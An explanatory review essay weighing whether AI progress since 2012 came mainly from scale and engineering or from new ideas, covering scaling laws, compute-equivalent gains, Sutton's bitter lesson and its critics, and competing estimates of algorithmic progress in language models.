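# Has AI progress come mainly from scale and engineering, or from new ideas?

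## What is in dispute, and how is algorithmic progress measured?

AI systems have become far more capable since about 2012, as developers trained them with vastly more computation and better methods. Hardly anyone in the field disputes either change, but people disagree about how much of the improvement in methods came from patient engineering on known techniques and how much came from a handful of new ideas.

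Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes the case for engineering. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) describes the field's routine as taking a system that works, making some part of it larger, fixing what breaks and scaling up again. His view resembles the "bitter lesson" the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew in 2019, that general methods able to exploit growing compute win in the end. Other results support the case for new ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods and traced most of the efficiency gain they could account for to two changes. The larger was the replacement of the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, by the transformer, the kind behind today's language models. The remaining disagreement is about how much scale and ideas each contributed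 and how much credit each deserves. Clark accepts that a paradigm-shifting idea turns up every so often and names the transformer as one, while Gundlach and colleagues find that the gains from such ideas grow with the compute spent on them.

How much progress came from engineering and how much from new ideas matters for automating AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, today's systems are strong at coding and at running experiments that someone else has specified, but much weaker at choosing goals. Those strengths might be enough to sustain progress if most of it came from engineering, but choosing goals becomes the bottleneck if most of it came from rare ideas.

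### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the network predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, which Google's DeepMind laboratory built in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

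Two network designs come up often in this debate. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. A transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on every earlier token.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training is what follows, such as training the model to follow instructions or rewarding it for correct answers. Most estimates of algorithmic progress cover pretraining, partly because developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes.

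The loss measures how badly the model predicts. In pretraining, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2.5 means about 8%.

Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and researchers call the formula they fit to that regularity a scaling law. Its simplest form is

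loss = floor + *a* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is training compute and the floor, *a* and α are constants estimated from many training runs. The floor is the loss that an ideal predictor would still suffer, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The excess above the floor shrinks as compute grows, and α sets how fast. This version condenses a longer formula from the team that built Chinchilla, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who gave one term to the error from having too few parameters and another to the error from training on too little text. When a developer divides the compute between parameters and text in the best way, those two terms merge into a single power of *C*.

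Because the exponent α is small, progress through compute alone requires very large increases in compute. Gundlach and colleagues fit α at 0.093 for a modern transformer, which means that halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. The Chinchilla team's formula implies an α of 0.154, which reduces the multiple to about 90. The two teams used different text and tokenized it differently, so the constants are specific to each set-up, and extrapolating from them over many orders of magnitude is risky.

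### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a lab changes its training method and the loss drops from 3.00 to 2.93. It is hard to tell from those two figures whether the improvement is important. The compute-equivalent gain is a more useful measure. It is how many times more compute the old method, called the reference algorithm, would need to match the new one.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements made after pretraining, such as giving a model a web browser. They measure how much better a model using the new method performs than one using the old method, both with compute *C*. They then estimate *C*′, the compute the old method would need to match the better result. The gain is *C*′ divided by *C*.

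Suppose, using made-up but realistic constants, that the floor is 2, *a* is 100 and α is 0.1. The old method reaches a loss of 3 at 10^20 FLOP and a loss of 2.5 at about 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times more. A new method with a gain of 2× needs half as much compute for each, 5 × 10^19 FLOP for a loss of 3 and about 5 × 10^22 for a loss of 2.5. On a chart with compute along the bottom, where each step multiplies by ten, the new curve is the old one shifted left by a fixed distance. The lab can use half the compute to reach the same loss, or it can use the full 10^20 FLOP and lower the loss slightly, from 3 to 2.93. A competitor with the old method would have to double its compute to match that.

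If the new curve is also steeper, meaning that the new method has a larger α, sliding the old curve sideways no longer reproduces it. The gain then has no single value. It grows with compute, so it keeps rising as budgets rise, even if nobody improves the new method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an illustration in which a method's gain is 2× at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000× at 10^25. A researcher who tries such a method only on small models will underrate it, and might even discard it, since a method could do worse than the old one at small scale and better at large scale.

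Gundlach and colleagues define an innovation's gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), such that the new method on *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP matches the old method on *C* FLOP. The innovation is scale-invariant if *f* is constant and scale-dependent if *f* changes with *C*. In practice, when *f* changes, it usually grows. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction using the terms "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent". It classifies each new method by comparing it with its predecessor at a baseline amount of compute and again at a larger one.

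Davidson's recipe starts from the new method's compute budget, while Gundlach's function starts from the old method's. The two agree if the gain is constant. If the gain grows with compute, Davidson's recipe gives a larger number for the same *C*, because it compares the methods at a lower loss.

The size of a gain also depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions, was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute at following instructions, but nothing on many other language tests. They warn that a gain equivalent to five times the compute on one test may be less useful overall than having five times the compute. If the old method levels off below the new one's performance, no amount of compute closes the gap, so the gain is undefined.

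### From single methods to progress over time

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, whatever the cause. Researchers have tried to measure it in quite different ways.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted how many operations later networks needed to match the accuracy that the network AlexNet reached in 2012 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This fixed-target measure is easy to interpret, but it requires a target that old and new systems can both reach.

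*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to more than 200 published evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The law is modified so that a parameter or a token of training data counts for more in later models, and the yearly rate of that increase is the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress. The estimate is therefore a residual, covering whatever model size and data volume leave unexplained. In a later article for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, conceded that the statistical model has a serious weakness. It treats all labs at a given date as having equally good methods, which is plainly false.

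A third method is to run experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained models themselves and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a procedure called ablation. Because so little changes between runs, the cause of a difference is much clearer than in published results. But their largest transformers had about 29 million parameters, some 2,400 times fewer than Chinchilla, so any conclusion about frontier models requires extrapolation.

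Effective compute is the compute a lab physically used multiplied by the gain from better methods. A lab that quadruples its compute while its methods improve by 2× has eight times the effective compute. This measure treats better methods and more compute as interchangeable, but sometimes they are not. Epoch AI gives the example of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model appears to need very little compute for what it can do, because the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the large one. Distillation also does not carry a lab beyond the best model it already has, whereas a real increase in compute would.

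### Scale, engineering and conceptual innovation

None of these measures separates new ideas from bug fixes. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean everything except compute, including the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters during training), and the balance between parameters and data. A 2× gain from better settings therefore counts the same as a 2× gain from a new architecture. Even an accurate rate of algorithmic progress cannot show whether engineering or ideas produced it, so the dispute needs its own terms.

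Scale means applying more compute, data or parameters to a known method, such as training the same transformer on ten times as much text. Engineering means making a known method run correctly and efficiently, including tuning, debugging and the systems work needed to use thousands of chips together. FlashAttention counts as engineering here, though it took some cleverness, because it computes exactly the same attention step as before but moves data between a chip's memories more efficiently. A conceptual innovation is a change of method that tuning the old method would not have produced. The transformer is the clearest example, since no adjustment to an LSTM's settings would turn it into a transformer.

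Much engineering work is hard to classify as either compute growth or algorithmic progress. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company whose training run uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then find a clever way to bring it back to 60%. An insider could record a 1.5× algorithmic gain. An outsider would see unchanged utilisation and a bigger cluster, and would record only growth in compute, which hides the kind of work Clark has in mind. Recording both the gain and the growth in compute would count the same work twice. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, suspects that some of the fast rates of progress quoted by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contain this mistake.

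The measures differ in whether they capture improvements such as faster library code. Hernandez and Brown count operations, so code that performs the same operations in less time does not change their figure. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, argue that their statistical estimate does capture such improvements.

Improvements in data are even harder to classify as scale, engineering or new ideas. Collecting ten times as much text is scale. Filtering out low-quality text looks like engineering, and Patel and Han (2026) call it "data engineering" in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Having a strong model write practice problems for a weaker one is arguably a new method. Comparing models trained on different data is also difficult, because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it. Patel and Han varied the training text and scored their models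 mostly on multiple-choice questions instead of loss.

Researchers disagree about how to classify data. Hernandez and Brown list it as a separate driver of AI progress, alongside algorithms and compute. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted includes only the quantity of text, so improvements in its quality show up as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and leave it out of their main total because they consider the available estimates too uncertain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) objects to calling everything except compute "algorithmic", proposes separating compute, algorithms and data, and bets that data accounts for much of what is now called algorithmic progress. The essay supports this with professional experience rather than detailed measurements.

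Part of the dispute is therefore about how to classify work on training data. Someone who counts cleaning and writing training text as engineering will credit engineering with a large share of recent progress, while someone who counts data as scale can conclude from the same training runs that engineering contributed fairly little.

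## What does the bitter lesson say, and does it say engineering was enough?

People who credit scale for AI's progress often cite Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to exploit computation had beaten the alternatives by a large margin.

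Sutton's explanation starts with the price of computation, which falls exponentially. During a short research project, the available computation looks fixed, so the obvious way to do better is to build in what experts know about the problem. A little later, far more computation is available, and a simpler method that can use it outperforms the one built on expert knowledge. A researcher could in principle pursue both approaches, but Sutton thinks this is hard in practice because time spent on one is taken from the other, people grow attached to their choice, and expert knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

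He rests the lesson on four observations about the field's history:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

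Search here means having the computer try out a great many possibilities, and learning means having the system adjust itself from data or experience.

A made-up example shows how expert knowledge can give a system an early lead that it later loses. Suppose a hand-built system makes half as many errors as a general learning system on today's computers. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 5% of the hand-built system's errors and 20% of the learning system's. The learning system catches up after about four such increases, or 10,000 times the compute, and then pulls ahead. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, that takes about 27 years on a constant budget, far longer than a typical research project.

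Sutton's first case is chess. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that drew on human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting special features of the game, but this proved irrelevant, or worse, once programs searched at scale and learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

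The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a statistical process and calculate the most likely words from the sound, but need much more computation. The statistical entrants won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and even more on computation. Early vision researchers wrote programs to detect edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, a hand-designed way of describing distinctive points in an image. Modern networks learn their own features and have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the picture.

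Sutton recommends building in only "meta-methods", meaning methods that can find structure on their own. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and he advises researchers against hand-coding even simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry.

### Hand-built knowledge and new general methods

In all four cases, people who wrote their knowledge of a problem into a program lost, and the winners included people who invented general methods. The switch from rules about phonemes to hidden Markov models counts as a conceptual innovation, because tuning the rules could not have produced the new models. Sutton writes that computation became effective once it was plentiful and someone had found a good use for it.

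He was more explicit in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* (2025). Sutton described AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as in some sense a scaled-up version of the earlier backgammon program TD-Gammon, but with an innovation in how it searched. He said that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters, contains nothing that makes a network generalize well. Researchers fiddle until they find a network that does, and he wants algorithms that produce good generalization reliably. He also expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Sutton does not think the field has all the methods it needs.

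The language researcher Anna Rogers separates a "soft" reading of the essay from a "hard" one in the post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). The soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. The hard reading is that scale is all you need, which Rogers doubts many language researchers seriously believe. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, attributes the slogan "scale is all you need" to a misinterpretation, by Sutton or by his readers, and points out that if it were literally true, the only work left would be adding compute and gathering data.

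Sutton's cases support the soft reading but cannot support the hard one, because in every case the method changed along with the compute. Showing that ideas did not matter would require evidence that the old method would have done about as well with the new compute.

### Clark's loop

Jack Clark's May 2026 account is more moderate than the slogan and more specific than Sutton's essay. Clark says researchers usually scale a working system, fix what breaks and scale it again, which he calls "meat and potatoes" work that needs very few unexpected insights. He thinks much of the remaining work is rerunning existing experiments with different settings. Intuition helps researchers pick which settings to vary, but software can pick them too, as it did in early work on neural architecture search, the automated search for better network designs.

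Clark allows for exceptions such as the transformer and the mixture-of-experts model. The latter is a network divided into many sub-networks that runs only a few of them on each token, so a very large model needs much less computation than its size suggests. Thomas Edison's ratio of 1% inspiration to 99% perspiration still feels right to him.

From this he infers that even relatively uncreative AI systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than systems capable of novel insights. He puts the chance of an AI system autonomously training its successor at about 60% by the end of 2028 but only 30% by the end of 2027, because he thinks research needs some creativity and unorthodox thinking. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current paradigm has a fundamental flaw that human invention must fix. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out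 how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), the AI researcher Herbie Bradley doubts that models will take over the higher-level skills of research taste and creativity.

Sutton compares kinds of method over decades, while Clark describes how researchers spend their days. Clark's description is plausible, and he is well placed to give it, but the work that takes most of the time need not produce most of the gain. Suppose a lab spends 99% of its time on the loop and cuts the compute it needs tenfold through a hundred small fixes, while one new architecture that took 1% of its time cuts it tenfold again. The two contributed equally. Clark's data can't settle how past gains were split, because they measure how well current AI systems do research tasks.

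### Did human ingenuity move elsewhere?

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still putting their ingenuity into AI systems, only in different places. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard tool for labelling images. Its designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thinks that making the network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. For most problems, people also have to choose the network's architecture and the training regime.

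Brooks finds human knowledge in the training data too. One network trained for driving mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise a colour under different lighting. Developers could try to fix this by collecting and labelling far more images, but he thinks that builds in human knowledge just as much as programming colour perception directly would. Chip designers do something similar when they tailor hardware to a particular kind of network. His better lesson is that people should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

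Sutton and Brooks disagree less about vision than they seem to. Sutton's essay lists convolution among the things modern networks build in, although this fits poorly with his advice against building in symmetries, since indifference to position is a symmetry. The better defence of Sutton is that some kinds of ingenuity stay useful longer than others. A rule about chess pawns helps only in chess and gains little from a faster computer, while a good network design helps with many tasks and can keep improving results as compute grows. Brooks's objection therefore does little to weaken the lesson about expert knowledge, but it weakens the slogan considerably. He is right that people designed the architectures and training regimes, which are what estimates of algorithmic progress try to capture.

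Brooks also argued that the approach would become too expensive, because Moore's law was slowing and only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who describes himself as a non-expert outsider to AI, agreed in his notes on Sutton's essay that the slowdown would gradually weaken the lesson. But he guessed that compute per dollar might still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, and expected many organisations to become willing to spend millions of dollars to train a network.

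Rogers argues that scaling a language model increases its dependence on human knowledge, because people have to write its training text, whereas a program that plays chess or Go can generate as many games as it needs. Developers now run "data ablations", in which they choose training text according to how well the resulting model does on selected benchmarks. To Rogers this looks like the old practice of writing patterns by hand, with batches of examples in place of the patterns. Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that language models are a way of using massive computation and of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that whether they are a case of the bitter lesson is an interesting question. A defender could answer that Sutton's essay is about what researchers build in, and that nobody wrote the internet to train a model. That answer works better for text scraped in bulk than for text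 that developers select or commission.

### Is the lesson precise enough to test?

Other critics accept Sutton's history but doubt that it can guide anyone. Jacob Sussmilch, in *Beyond the Bitter Lesson*, argues that "leveraging computation" is so loose a term that people can claim almost any winning strategy as an example after the fact. He cites chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step. This seems to fit the lesson because the model computes more for each answer, but it also encodes a human idea about how people reason, which Sutton warned against. Sussmilch adds that mixture-of-experts models, lower-precision arithmetic and hand-tuned chip code all make better use of compute, yet call for entirely different expertise. Sutton's essay doesn't help a lab choose among them.

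Nielsen finds a similar vagueness in Sutton's word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. He also thinks the chess story is more complicated, and calls Deep Blue a hybrid. It evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many based on deep knowledge of chess. One feature adjusted the value of a rook whose path was blocked by a pawn that might soon capture something, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in the second game against Kasparov. The later program AlphaZero started with only the rules and taught itself chess, as Sutton would predict, but Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

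Nielsen also gives counterexamples from outside games. Better algorithms, which came from human understanding, have contributed far more to factoring large integers than Moore's law has. Physicists who apply machine learning to lattice field theory, a way of simulating particle interactions, report that some problems are nearly hopeless until they build the relevant symmetries into the network. Nielsen concludes that the bitter lesson is a useful heuristic but no substitute for trying things out.

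These criticisms succeed against the lesson as a slogan, but one version of it can be tested by experiment. Researchers could train the specialised and general methods at several amounts of compute and see whether the general one closes the gap or extends its lead. In the made-up example above, they would measure the 5% and the 20% instead of arguing about which method "leverages computation". The two rates determine where the curves cross, so the results would also give a timescale.

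Language models now handle open-ended requests on almost any subject, which makes one older objection to the bitter lesson look weak. Gary Marcus argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that Sutton took his examples from bounded problems, such as playing a game or recognising objects and speech, while common sense is unbounded. Sutton told Patel that the models' success surprised him too, because language had seemed different.

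### Scoring 20 years of vision papers

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general models, describes most of this debate as assertion and isolated demonstration, with Sutton's own argument resting on history. Yousefi and Collins (2024) tried to bring in data in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*. They sampled about 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Three language models read each paper's title and abstract and gave it five ratings from 0 to 10, for how strongly it favoured learning over hand-engineering, search over rules of thumb, methods that scale with compute, general methods over specific ones, and fundamental principles over imitation of human thinking.

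The three models' ratings agreed moderately well on four of the questions (0.57 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the score for fundamental principles was only 0.18. The average ratings for learning and for scaling with compute rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The rating for search did not rise similarly, so vision researchers took up only learning, one of the two methods Sutton recommended.

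Yousefi and Collins also checked whether papers more closely aligned with the lesson drew more citations. Among papers from 2015, the total alignment score accounted for 17% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), and for about 13% in each of the next two years. In 2017, one extra point out of 50 was associated with roughly 20% more citations. They conclude that the lesson has become increasingly important in computer vision, but their yearly figures look more like a burst while deep learning was taking over the field. The share was 5% or less in every year before 2015, and it ranged from 0.2% to 9% after 2017.

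Yousefi and Collins acknowledge several limitations of their study, including a single conference, no human ratings to check against and no text beyond the abstract. Citations also reflect what researchers found useful or fashionable, which is quite different from what made systems better. For the dispute over ideas and engineering, though, the scoring scheme is a bigger problem. In their sample output, the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer received 9 for learning, 8 for search, 9 for scaling with compute and 9 for generality. The transformer is the standard example of a conceptual innovation, yet its abstract also scores as a close match to the bitter lesson, so high scores don't distinguish new ideas from the scaling of old ones.

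### What the essay predicts about gains in efficiency

Sutton predicts that as compute grows, the advantage from expert knowledge of a particular task will shrink and the advantage from general methods that exploit compute will grow. Such methods are what Gundlach and colleagues call scale-dependent innovations, and their finding that the gains from the transformer rise with compute fits his prediction.

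The prediction may not hold indefinitely. Patel suggested to Sutton that hand-crafted solutions lose because human researchers are scarce while compute grows exponentially. If AI systems did the research, the number of researchers would grow with compute, and hand-crafting might become worthwhile again. Sutton doubted that AI systems would do better by importing expertise than by learning from experience. But he also called the lesson an "empirical observation" about 70 years of history, which need not hold for the next 70.

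Sutton's essay doesn't address how much of the gains in efficiency came from new ideas and how much from engineering. A new architecture and a better-tuned optimizer are both general methods, and he doesn't estimate how many such improvements the field needed or how much each contributed. His argument rests on the falling price of compute, while algorithmic progress reduces the amount of compute a task requires. The price could fall at the same rate no matter how much or how little methods improved.

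## How much of the gain came from compute and how much from better methods?

Researchers have been trying since 2020 to measure how much better methods contributed, which Sutton's essay does not do. The first widely quoted figure came from Hernandez and Brown, who retrained well-known open-source image recognition networks. They found that matching AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Chips that doubled in power every two years, as Moore's law predicts, would have gained about 11× over the same seven years. Progress was faster in translation, where a 2017 transformer used 61 times less compute than a 2014 system to reach the same performance.

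The 44× figure applies to one level of accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticises this approach because a different accuracy target would give a different rate. Erdil and Besiroglu avoided the problem by fitting a statistical model to many image classifiers, and they estimated a shorter halving time of nine months. They attributed roughly 45% of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

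### A halving every eight months

Most later work on language models starts from the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Their final dataset has 231 models, and they evaluated 25 models themselves. All the results are for Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. They measure performance by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as choosing the next token from 20 equally likely ones.

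Their formula adapts the one from the Chinchilla team:

loss = *A* / (*N* × *g*^*t*)^α + *B* / (*D* × *h*^*t*)^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *t* is the time in years since a reference date. The factors *g* and *h* are the yearly improvements in how well models use parameters and data. If *h* is 2, one token in 2020 has the same effect as two tokens in 2019. The formula leaves out the floor, because the data were too noisy to estimate it and including it barely changed the result.

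In the fitted version, β is 0.040, and each year lowers the logarithm of the data term by 0.036. A year of progress had the same effect as multiplying the training text by e^(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5. The same calculation for parameters gives only about 1.06. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two factors multiply to about 2.6× a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.7 months. The paper's median estimate is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

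Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula by checking how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months for the compute needed to reach a given performance. The separate rates for parameters and data are much less certain, and neither differs significantly from zero. Only their combination is stable, because when one is overestimated the other is underestimated. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, the main estimate is still about eight months, but the 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a yearly gain of anywhere from 64× to 1.5×.

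The total gain of 22,000× often quoted from this work is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues extended their yearly rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, and they point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×. The total is also extremely sensitive to the rate. A halving every 7.5 months gives 22,000×, but a halving every 8.4 months would give about 7,400×, and the two ends of the 95% interval would give about 190× and 17 million×.

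Over the same nine years, the physical compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. Multiplying this by the gain from better methods gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where compute accounts for about 58% of the rise and better methods for 42%.

### Splitting the credit for performance

The 58% is a share of effective compute, not of performance. To divide up the improvement in performance, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, because each factor's contribution depends on what else has already changed.

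Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 40, better methods alone would lower it to 70, and both together would lower it to 30. If we add compute first, it accounts for 60 points of the drop and methods account for the other 10. If we add methods first, they account for 30 points and compute accounts for 40. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over the two orders, which gives 50 points (71%) for compute and 20 points (29%) for methods.

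Ho and colleagues divided the improvement among four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. They compared pairs of well-known models and used the fitted formula to predict the perplexity of each combination of factors. Better methods accounted for about 41% of the improvement between a recurrent network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, and about 5% between a 2018 transformer and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Across all the pairs, scaling compute and data accounted for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%.

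The share of the gain that came from better methods fell over time because developers began to increase compute much faster. Ho and colleagues found that progress in methods did not slow after 2018 and, if anything, sped up slightly.

These percentages are a poor guide to the importance of ideas, because the formula includes a model's size, training data and date, but not its design. A transformer and an LSTM from the same month therefore count as equally advanced. For the step from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer, the formula attributes only about 21% of the gain to methods, the same share it would assign to any two years of average progress with the same increase in scale. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution separately, by adding a term for it. In the published version, they describe the Shapley figures as illustrative, because these rely on point estimates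 with wide uncertainty.

### Reading the rate off a trend line

A simpler way to estimate the rate is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, plot their compute against their release dates, and measure how steeply the line falls. This method needs no formula for how loss depends on compute.

As a check, Ho and colleagues measured how quickly the compute needed to match a given model fell. It halved every 14.9 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, a large language model from 2019, and every 5.9 months for models that matched GPT-2. The two targets are similar in difficulty, but one halving time is about 2.5 times the other, so they preferred the statistical model.

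Results for recent models are even more erratic. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applies the trend-line method to models from 2023 to 2025. It uses an index that averages ten benchmarks and draws a separate line for each score level. The median line falls 16× a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls nearly 60×.

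The rates for individual levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. The 2× comes from two models released five weeks apart, and the 30,000× from a series of models released over less than seven months. Over such short periods, even a small difference between models can become enormous when converted into a yearly rate. In an extreme example from Anson Ho's 2026 article for Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction each month compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year.

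A critic in the comments on the MIRI post argued that the result was driven by Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers many people think used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the post's author reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average dropped to 44×. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the wide spread made the method unreliable. The author replied that nearly all the rates were above the usually quoted 3× a year, and guessed 20× overall, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

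The method also measures what the post calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can reproduce a capability after someone has reached it. The dispute over scale and methods requires a slightly different measure. Unlike the leader, followers know that the target is achievable and can distil models that already reach it. They may therefore need far less compute than the leader did, even if the leader's own methods have hardly improved. Newer models may also score well partly because developers trained them with particular benchmarks in mind.

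### Fitting a model, and what can go wrong

Statistical models use more of the data, but they have to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, which is hard because compute grew over time. If compute helps less than a model assumes, better methods must have contributed more, and the estimated rate at which methods improved goes up.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to solve this by measuring the effect of compute directly. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They compared models within families that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so that differences within a family reflected compute alone. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each.

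On average, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute raised capability by 0.168 points. At a fixed amount of compute, better methods raised the capability of leading models by about 0.297 points a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives about 6×, so a year of better methods raised capability about as much as using 6 times more compute. Estimating the benefit of compute from the Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, while using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20×. The measured benefit is smaller in Llama 3.1, and small changes in it have a large effect on the result because it is part of the exponent. The full range is 1× to 50× a year.

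*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a similar approach but measures capability by time horizon, as estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper estimates how strongly the time horizon responds to compute, works out how much effective compute must have grown to explain the trend, and subtracts the growth in physical compute. This leaves about 3.5× a year for better methods. The time horizon reflects post-training as well as pretraining, but the estimate of how it responds to compute comes from just two model families.

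Parker Whitfill, an economist who co-wrote that paper, had raised a more basic problem a few months earlier in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025). The note starts from the weakness that Ho later conceded, that the formula treats all labs at a given date the same. A lab decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work, so the quality of its methods is probably correlated with the amount of compute it uses, and the formula cannot separate their effects.

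The direction of the error depends on the sign of the correlation between scale and the quality of a lab's methods. Labs with large budgets may also have the best methods, since the same skilled teams are responsible for both. Some of the gain from their methods would then be credited to scale, and the estimate of algorithmic progress would be too low. But a lab with better methods may feel less need to scale, because it can release the leading model with a modest amount of data while a weaker rival needs a huge amount. The estimate would then be too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and as 93% with a correlation of −0.5.

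Whitfill has some evidence that the estimate is too high, an objection Ho called "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper. In experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, β is around 0.37, about nine times the 0.04 from Ho and colleagues' fit. Using 0.37 in the calculation above cuts the yearly gain in data efficiency from about 2.5× to about 1.1×. Over nine years, that compounds to a little more than a doubling, instead of a gain of thousands of times.

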